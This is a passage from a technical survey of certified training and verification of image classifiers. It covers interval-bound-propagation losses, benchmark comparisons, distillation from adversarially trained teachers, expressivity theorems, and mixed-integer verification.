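- CC-IBP mixes the margins. It computes the loss from (1 − alpha) · (margin at the attack point) + alpha · (IBP's lower bound on the margin).
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: alpha · interval loss + (1 − alpha) · adversarial loss.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to (interval loss)^alpha · (adversarial loss)^(1 − alpha).

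In the proof for CC-IBP, the attack point lies in the perturbation box, so its margin is at least IBP's lower bound. Any weighted average of the two lies between them and falls as alpha, the weight on IBP's bound, rises. A lower margin means a higher loss, so the loss rises with alpha.

In the worked example, CC-IBP's mixed margin is 1 − 2 alpha, so CC-IBP and SABR give the same loss when alpha equals lambda. The table assumes that the attack finds the true minimum.

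| Alpha or lambda | SABR and CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The best alpha depends strongly on the perturbation radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter, because the interval loss can be very large when the bounds are loose. At 2/255, the attack also searches a box 2.1 times as wide as the one the verifier checks, which further emphasizes the adversarial part.

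### Retuning every method under one protocol

New methods usually looked better than old ones partly because their inventors had tuned them more carefully. Researchers also copied scores for competing methods from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers and time limits. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues trained and verified all the methods in one library and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. Some programs, for example, updated the stored mean and variance between the attack and the loss calculation, so the two steps used slightly different networks.

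The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
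| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats plain IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in natural accuracy. At 8/255, it leads by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy, or 13 images out of 10,000. Its natural accuracy is still almost 6 points higher, so at this radius the newer methods seem to lose less natural accuracy than plain IBP but certify hardly any more images.

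### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of accuracies can mislead, because every method can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. The table shows the two ends of each front, with natural accuracy first.

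| Benchmark | Method | Highest natural accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
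| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

SABR and MTL-IBP clearly lead at the two small radii. SABR tends to have higher natural accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy, though their best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by only 0.12 points. That difference is too small to show which method is better, because results varied across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5 points.

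At 8/255, all four methods reach a certified accuracy of about 35%. Every network on the combined front with a natural accuracy above 59.12% was trained with IBP or CROWN-IBP, the two oldest methods. However, the search capped alpha and lambda at 0.5, and several of the best settings for SABR and MTL-IBP at this radius were at or near that limit, so a wider search might have improved their results. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the methods are again nearly equal, and plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 94.00%.

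Tuning made the clearest difference for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. CTBench reported 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy for SABR, well behind MTL-IBP. The new search reached 40.61% and 28.86% with lambda at 0.002, so much of MTL-IBP's earlier lead came from poor settings for SABR.

A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 used only incomplete verification. At 2/255, CC-IBP did slightly better than MTL-IBP at high natural accuracies and slightly worse at high certified accuracies, and Exp-IBP was a little behind both. At 8/255, the three were nearly the same, with MTL-IBP ahead.

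These scores are too optimistic because the search for settings used the test images. The scores dropped when the team used a separate validation set, but part of that drop may have come from training on fewer images, since a fifth of the training set was held out for validation.

The search may also have missed good networks. Exact verification takes too long to run on every candidate, so the team ranked candidates by faster incomplete methods and ran the exact verifier only on the finalists. For MTL-IBP, the two rankings of the finalists had a correlation of 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, so at 2/255 the incomplete methods poorly predicted which network would do best under exact verification. Even with this shortcut, verifying MTL-IBP's finalists at 2/255 took about 1,300 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the training search.

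### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 improve the adversarial part of the loss through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. It has better natural accuracy than any certified network but is almost impossible to verify.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which compares the teacher's and student's features, meaning their values just before the last affine layer. For each feature, the method computes an interval by mixing the student's value at the attack point with its IBP bounds, in the same proportions as CC-IBP. It then measures the distance from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image to the farther end of that interval, and sums the squared distances over all features. The training loss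 is the CC-IBP loss plus a small multiple of this sum.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports these averages over six training runs:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet (64 by 64), 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

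Natural accuracy rose by one to three points in every setting. Certified accuracy rose by about a point or less, and the change at 8/255 was within the range of random variation. The student was much easier to verify than the teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

Melis and colleagues take a simpler approach with AD-CERT. They keep the interval loss in MTL-IBP but replace the adversarial loss with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities at the attack point are from the teacher's on the unperturbed image. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin (the correct class's logit minus a rival's) grows, whereas the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% and a rival 5%, the student's ideal margin over that rival is ln(0.90/0.05)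 ≈ 2.9. The team suggests that this makes the loss smoother.

In a comparison with the same teacher and software, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. This probably exaggerates the difference, because CC-Dist ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and its own paper reports 64.60% for a single network. CC-Dist had higher natural accuracy in every such comparison.

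Distillation also faces strong competition from plain tuning. The next table compares both methods with the MTL-IBP networks that reached the highest certified accuracy in the search by Kaulen and colleagues. The verifiers and time limits differ, so small differences between columns may not be real.

| Benchmark | MTL-IBP, retuned | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.10% / 64.61% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
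| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.87% / 35.74% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.75% / 30.67% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

On Tiny ImageNet, tuning alone gave about 2.5 percentage points more certified accuracy than either distillation method. Nobody seems to have applied the same tuning to a distillation method yet, which is the obvious next experiment.

### The gap to ordinary accuracy

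With standard training, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to Mao and colleagues. At 2/255, the CC-Dist network in the table is about 10 points less accurate and has certificates for roughly 65% of the images. At 8/255, it is about 36 points less accurate. It misclassifies nearly half of the unperturbed images and has certificates for only about 36%, which few applications could accept.

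On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, CC-Dist's accuracy is only about 4 points below the 47.96% of standard training, but CNN7 classifies this dataset poorly even with standard training. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy has more than doubled since the interval training of 2018, from 6.13% to 14.12%, but this is still very low for a radius of one brightness level.

Even at 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, about 4.5 points higher than any interval-trained network in the tables, and a natural accuracy of 54.84%. SortNet is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. Each score can therefore move by at most epsilon, so a prediction with a margin above 2 epsilon is certified without bound propagation. At the small radii, SortNet is well behind the interval-trained networks, with certified accuracies of 56.94% on CIFAR-10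 and 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Do these certificates make a deployed system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate shows only that the predicted label stays the same near the given input, not that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because the test images come with correct labels, but a deployed system doesn't have them.

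Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can find certified adversarial examples, meaning altered inputs that the verifier certifies with a wrong label. An attack can cause such an error only if it changes the input by more than the certified radius. Suppose a system receives an altered input x′ and certifies its label at radius epsilon. If the attacker changed each coordinate of the original input x by at most epsilon, x lies in the box around x′, so the network gives both the same label, and any error would have occurred without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker whose changes have a known limit.

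The harder problem is that real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. If the limit is 8/255 per pixel, changing one pixel by 9/255 is enough to leave the certified box, and so is rotating the image slightly. The certificate also doesn't cover stolen models or poisoned training data. It may even help an attacker by showing which nearby inputs are not worth trying, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

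They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none, to which they answer that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other defences. The second is that certified training is basic research for specialists, who understand its limits, to which they answer that less technical people will eventually rely on it. Both answers are about how people describe and use certificates, and their evidence on users' expectations comes from studies of privacy guarantees. The first reply seems right to the extent that small pixel changes are a real threat in a given application, but for most applications nobody has shown that they are the main threat.

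The move to unsound losses has also made it harder to check each input as it arrives, which requires a fast verifier. IBP is fast enough, but at small radii many of the best current networks' certificates come from an exact verifier that may run for minutes on one image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* acknowledges that this rules out checking inputs in real time. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to train networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to gain a few more certificates.

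## Which functions can a network represent and still be certified by intervals?

Networks trained for certification misclassify many images that ordinary networks classify correctly. Training may be failing to find better networks, or none may exist because interval bounds are too loose for any network that computes a sufficiently complicated function. Theorems published since 2019 mostly support the first explanation, provided that the network can be very large and the bounds can be slightly inexact.

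### One function, two networks

As with formulas, a network's interval bounds depend on how it computes a function. Take the function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Two networks that compute it are

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Let x lie in [0, 2]. In the nested network, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1] and the output lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range. The other network gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

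The classical universal approximation theorem says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. It doesn't say whether any of those networks has tight interval bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that some do. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any tolerance δ above zero. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set,

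- IBP's lower bound is within δ of the true minimum of f on B, and
- IBP's upper bound is within δ of the true maximum of f on B.

A single network has to do this for all boxes. When the box is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical theorem.

### Building such a network for |x|

The proof constructs the network, and the example below simplifies that construction for f(x) = |x| on [−1, 1]. The obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computes |x| exactly, but for x in [−0.6, 0.6] IBP gives it the range [0, 1.2] instead of the true range [0, 0.6].

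The construction cuts the function's values into slices, here four slices of height 0.25. Let clip(v) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − v)), which cuts v off at 0 and 1. For k = 0, 1, 2, 3:

1. Build a ramp on each side of zero: rightₖ = clip(4x − k) and leftₖ = clip(−4x − k).
2. Add the ramps and cut the sum off at 1: sliceₖ = 1 − ReLU(1 − rightₖ − leftₖ).
3. Add the four slices and divide by 4.

The result equals |x| exactly. For x in [−0.6, 0.6], the interval bounds are:

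| Values in the slice | Each ramp | Slice | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.8] | 0.20 |
| 0.75 to 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | 0 |

The upper bound is now 0.7 instead of 1.2. IBP still treats the two ramps as independent, but the cut-off at 1 prevents this from loosening the upper bound in any slice that |x| fills completely. Only the slice that contains the true maximum can have too high an upper bound, and in this example the error is at most half the slice's height. With N slices, the total upper bound is therefore at most 1/(2N) too high.

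For a general function, Baader and colleagues replace the ramps with bumps. Each bump equals 1 on a box whose corners lie on a fine grid and falls to 0 just outside it. For each slice, the network adds up the bumps over all the regions where f lies far enough above the slice, then caps the sum at 1. The slices are needed as well as the grid because a large box covers many grid cells, whose errors would otherwise add up.

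With several inputs, a bump is the minimum of several ramps, cut off at zero. A ReLU network can compute a minimum, but not with exact interval bounds. For two numbers in [0, 1], the minimum also lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic on the paper's minimum network gives [−1, 1]. The construction uses steeper ramps to compensate for these loose bounds.

The paper illustrates the theorem with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], using five slices and a tolerance of 1.6. On [−1, 1], the true range of f is [−2, 2], but IBP on the network returns [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is sound for the network but too low for f. The theorem permits this because the network only approximates f.

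We can apply the theorem to a classifier's margins. Suppose a trained network is robust on 6,000 images, and its smallest margin within their perturbation boxes is 0.01. With a tolerance below 0.01, the theorem guarantees that another network exists that gives all 6,000 images the same labels and that IBP can certify on each.

### Other activations, and the size of the network

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to nearly all common activation functions. They call an activation squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the far left and far right, or if a small network of copies of it behaves this way. Sigmoid and tanh level off on their own, while ReLU does so when combined as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)). The same formula works for softplus and ELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

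Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number makes it almost a step from 0 to 1. The difference between two shifted steps marks an interval, and a further step applied to a sum over all the inputs marks a box. These steps are only approximate, so the construction uses slices of height δ/3 instead of δ/2.

With ReLUs, marking one box in m dimensions takes 4m + 2 neurons, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier construction. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is 3,138 neurons instead of 7,837. Nobody could build this network for images, though, because there are too many boxes. A grid with only ten cells along each of 784 inputs has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

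### Why no fast method can always find such a network

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer construction could avoid the exponential size. They studied a simpler problem, range approximation, where the task is to compute a network's minimum and maximum output over all inputs, each to within δ. The network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1.

If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both numbers is always close enough. For any smaller δ, even 0.49, the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

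The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input of 1 or 0, and with a step activation the logical operations become

- not X: 1 − x
- X and Y: step(x + y − 1.5)
- X or Y: step(x + y − 0.5).

Squashable activations can approximate the step function closely enough, including for inputs between 0 and 1. The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Approximating the maximum to within δ therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard.

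Range approximation is also coNP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. An example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. The paper's exact classification is "Δ₂-intermediate", for networks that run in polynomial time on inputs of finite precision. Here Δ₂ is the class of problems that we can state both as "there is a p such that for every q ..." and as "for every q there is a p such that ...". The range fits both forms: some inputs reach the two end points, and every input stays between them. "Intermediate" means at least as hard as NP and coNP but no harder than Δ₂. (Textbooks usually reserve the name Δ₂ for a possibly smaller class.)

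If a fast procedure could convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single IBP pass through the new network would approximate the old network's range. Approximating that range is NP-hard, so no such procedure exists unless P = NP.

This worst-case result rules out only a fast conversion that works for every network. Small, certifiable networks may still exist for the functions that matter in practice, and training may still find them.

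### A stronger theorem for floating-point networks

The theorems so far assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range. Rounding breaks the earlier proofs. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the minimum network of Baader and colleagues returns 0 instead of 10⁻⁹ for the inputs 1 and 10⁻⁹, because 1 + 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem than the original for this setting. The theorem covers any function of d real inputs, continuous or not, once its outputs are rounded to floating-point numbers. For each such function, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the rounded function's exact minimum and maximum on every box of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1. It follows that for any robust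 classifier, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved equally robust with intervals.

The theorem covers the usual 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats and the correctly rounded versions of ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, ELU, Mish, softplus, sigmoid and tanh. Roughly, the activation must be able to output zero and some moderate value, have a threshold that separates lower outputs from higher ones, and not be too steep.

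Exactness is possible because there are only finitely many inputs, and so only finitely many boxes. But each input coordinate can take about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point values between −1 and 1, and the theorem does not guarantee a network of practical size.

The theorem holds even for the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged. With real numbers, such a network could compute only affine functions, but floating-point rounding errors make its layers slightly nonlinear, and the proof uses this nonlinearity to build the other functions it needs.

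### What one hidden layer cannot do

A single hidden layer is enough for the classical approximation theorem, but Mirman and colleagues proved that it is not enough for interval certification. They place points on a line, with neighboring points 2 apart and labels that alternate between −1 and 1. The sign of the network's output is its predicted label.

The paper gives a recipe for a one-layer network that is robust on such points. For the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1, and with ReLUs that switch at the same place merged, it produces

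f(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x + 4) + 1.5 ReLU(x + 2) − 2 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 4).

The output is −1, 1 and −1 at the three points and crosses zero at −1 and 1, so the network is robust at every radius below 1. The interval bounds for a radius r are much worse:

| Point | Label | Interval bound nearest the wrong sign | IBP certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 + 2r | 0.50 |
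| 0 | 1 | 1 − 4r | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 + 5.5r | 0.18 |

The bounds get looser from left to right because each ReLU stays active once it turns on. In the true output, its slope cancels against the slopes of later ReLUs, but IBP adds their absolute values, and there are more slopes to add when there are more alternating points.

ReLUs that open to the left can share the burden but not remove it. Mirman and colleagues consider one-layer networks that output exactly −1 or 1 at the points. For any radius alpha up to 1, they prove that IBP cannot certify such a network at every point if there are at least

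2/alpha (rounded up) + 5

of them. (In this theorem alpha is a radius, not the loss weight from the previous section.) At a radius of 0.5, the limit is 9 points, and at 0.1 it is 25. The number of neurons makes no difference.

### What no ReLU network can do

Mirman and colleagues show that even with more layers, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape or size lets IBP certify all three of the same points, −2, 0 and 2, at every radius below 1. At radius 1, neighbouring boxes would touch.

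To see why, suppose one did. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. The paper's main theorem is that if a ReLU network gives several inputs the same output, then some box strictly inside the smallest box containing those inputs has an IBP interval that includes that output. Applied to the inputs −1 and 1, the theorem gives an interval [a, b], with −1 < a and b < 1, whose IBP bounds include zero. IBP therefore fails at some radius below 1.

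IBP loses precision where the network adds two numbers. Take the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. The two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. The midpoint of these pairs, (0.5, 0.5), also sums to 1. No input produces it, but IBP on the interval [−r, r] includes it once r reaches 0.5. The lower bound on the output is 1 − 2r, which is no longer positive at that radius, so certification fails for r ≥ 0.5. The proof is a case analysis of the possible operations in a ReLU network, and it shows that no arrangement of them avoids the problem.

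The sliced network for |x| does better. If we continue its slices up to |x| = 3 and subtract the result from 1, we get another classifier for the three points. At −2 and 2, its bounds are exact for every radius below 1. At 0, IBP certifies every radius below 0.875 with slices of height 0.25 and every radius below 0.995 with slices of height 0.01, but the limit stays below 1 however thin the slices are.

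The positive and negative theorems can both be true because we choose the network after the radius. For any radius r below 1, we can choose slices thin enough to certify it, but no single network works for every radius up to 1. As r approaches 1, the true margin 1 − r shrinks to zero, while any given network's bounds keep some error.

### What tighter relaxations can represent

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which continuous piecewise linear functions have a ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every box. They compared intervals with three tighter methods:

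- Linear bounds, as in CROWN, but with the same lower line, either 0 or z, at every unstable ReLU.
- The triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines as well as the upper one. It is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.
- Multi-neuron relaxations, which enclose several ReLUs of a layer jointly.

The table shows whether every function of each kind has such a network. The multi-neuron entry for the maximum comes from later work.

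| Method | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear bounds | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intervals can handle any function that only rises or only falls, because a network can build it from small steps that all go the same way, so nothing cancels. They fail on |x|, which linear bounds handle easily. If a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the upper bounds on the two terms over [−r, r] are the lines (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2, which add up to exactly r, the maximum of |x|. With linear bounds, a network with two hidden neurons can therefore solve the three-point problem, which no ReLU network can solve with intervals.

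The triangle relaxation also allows more ways to write the network. For example, −x + 2 ReLU(x) also computes |x|. On [−r, r], linear bounds that use 0 as the lower line for the ReLU give a minimum of −r, while the triangle relaxation gives the true minimum of 0. For convex functions with many kinks, the number of networks with exact triangle bounds grows exponentially.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on the maximum, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the upper line gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for the maximum is exact on every box under this relaxation. Close enough to some point where x = y, every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line, and such a network can do no better than the formula above. The limit applies only to networks that must build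 the maximum from ReLUs, since the earlier interval rule for max pooling finds the exact range in one step.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) showed that a joint relaxation solves this case. If the bound on ReLU(x − y) can depend on y, then x ≤ 1 implies ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the sum y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1.

But joint relaxations also have limits. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden neurons can reach the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. A convex set that contains the first two must also contain the third. The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 on the reachable points but equals 0 at (1, 1), so no relaxation that handles one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues extend the argument to relaxations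 that handle any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of the whole network.

They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network with exact joint bounds, and they contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle relaxation. The comparison is not quite fair, because their theorem covers one input set fixed in advance, while the impossibility result covers all boxes. Their proof adds a final stage that clips the output to the function's true minimum and maximum. On one fixed box, the same stage makes even plain IBP exact, but those two values must be known beforehand. The joint relaxation does have an advantage on the max function, where it is exact on every box.

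### Do these theorems explain the accuracy gap?

Mirman and colleagues' theorems don't seem strong enough to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although the paper presents them as an explanation. The result for all ReLU networks requires certification at every radius up to the point where boxes of different classes touch, whereas a benchmark fixes one radius. If no two images with different labels have touching boxes at that radius, some continuous function classifies all the boxes correctly with a margin, and the 2019 theorem then provides a network that IBP can certify on every image. The result for one hidden layer applies at a fixed radius, but the networks in use are deeper.

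The paper's own experiments give another reason for doubt. Its theorems do not cover activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value, which gives exact interval bounds for 1 − |x|. If the theorems described the main obstacle, switching to such an activation should help, but in the team's preliminary experiments it made networks no easier to train or certify. The team takes this as a sign that more general impossibility theorems exist, but the result is equally consistent with the obstacle lying elsewhere.

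Expressivity may matter more for networks of realistic size. The positive theorems allow exponentially many neurons, while a seven-layer convolutional network has a fixed number. Tight interval bounds also restrict the signs of its weights. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations would let a network of the same size represent more functions, if the optimization problems could be overcome. The earlier experiments with CROWN training support this at small radii but not at large ones.

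None of the theorems establishes how large a network must be to classify natural images accurately with tight interval bounds, or how well it would do on images it was not built for.

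## What do interval bounds do inside exact verifiers?

Exact verifiers have to settle properties for which interval bounds are too loose, but many still start with an interval pass because they need lower and upper bounds on every ReLU's input before the search can begin. These bounds don't affect the final answer, but they can cut the time needed to find it from hours to seconds.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

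A mixed-integer linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Affine layers are already linear. A ReLU is linear in each of its two states, so a binary variable p can select the state, with 0 for off and 1 for on.

Let a = ReLU(z), with z between l and u and l < 0 < u. The encoding is

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·p

a ≤ z − l(1 − p)

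p = 0 or p = 1.

If p = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes a ≤ z − l, which already holds because z is at least l. If p = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes a ≤ u, which also already holds. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The third and fourth constraints must each have no effect in one of the two states, and u and −l provide the slack for this. Optimization specialists call such numbers big-M constants. Any sound bounds will do, but if u were too small, the program would exclude values the network can produce and might certify an unsafe label.

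A stable ReLU needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the program uses a = z, and if u ≤ 0, it uses a = 0. Only unstable ReLUs add to the search, and k of them have up to 2^k combinations of states.

### Why loose constants slow the search

A solver starts with the linear relaxation, in which p may take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, the largest possible a occurs where the two upper limits meet, at p = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

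a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper line that CROWN uses. If the resulting bound on the margin is not positive, the solver picks a ReLU, creates one branch with p = 0 and one with p = 1, and solves the relaxation again in each. This procedure is branch and bound.

In the worked example with epsilon at 1, IBP gives l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin, and the integer program gives the true minimum of 1. Now suppose we carelessly use l = −20 and u = 20. The upper line becomes z/2 + 10, so

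m ≥ 3 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 − 20 = −17 − x₁ ≥ −18.

The table follows the search with each pair of constants. To certify the label, the solver needs a positive bound in every branch.

| State of the two ReLUs | Bound with −2 and 2 | Bound with −20 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0 | −18 |
| First off | 1 | −8 |
| First on | 0 | −9 |
| First on, second off | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 |
| First off, second on | Not needed | 1 |
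| Both off | Not needed | 3 |

Both searches prove that the margin is at least 1, because the constants have no effect once every p is 0 or 1. But with the loose constants, no branch closes until both ReLUs are fixed, so the solver has to try all four combinations. In a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, trying every combination would take impractically long.

### Intervals first, optimization only where needed

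A verifier can get tighter constants by minimizing and maximizing the input of each neuron under the constraints for the layers before it. These two problems per neuron can be linear programs, which use the relaxation, or integer programs, which give the exact range but may take exponential time.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduced this work by noting that a ReLU's bounds need no further tightening once they show that it is stable. Their progressive tightening handles each ReLU as follows:

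1. Compute an upper bound on its input with intervals. If it is at most 0, the ReLU is off, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound with intervals. If it is at least 0, the ReLU is on, so stop.
3. If the ReLU may be unstable, repeat both steps with linear programs and keep the better bounds.

In the first layer, the verifier uses only intervals, because they are already exact there.

The team tested their verifier on an MNIST network with epsilon at 0.1, removing one feature at a time. The table gives average seconds per image.

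| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Bounds for all valid images, not just the perturbation box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| The same constant M for both ends | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 |

Starting with interval bounds, which take less computation, halved the total time without changing the average number of branches the search visited.

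The third version leaves out almost an hour of one-time work on bounds that the verifier can reuse for every image. The last version, like several earlier verifiers, replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. An interval of [−0.1, 2] then becomes [−2, 2], which raises the relaxation's upper line at z = 0 from about 0.1 to 1.

With these improvements, Tjeng and colleagues found minimum adversarial perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and verified a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For the MNIST network in the table, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the box. They found that 4.38% did and proved the rest robust, whereas PGD had found adversarial examples for only 4.11%.

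### Stable neurons matter more than network size

The verifier's running time depended much more on the number of possibly unstable ReLUs than on the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. One, trained with the linear-relaxation method of Wong and Kolter, had 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The other, trained adversarially, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs but only 312 possibly unstable ones, took 46 seconds.

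Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs. They added a penalty for each ReLU to the adversarial training loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

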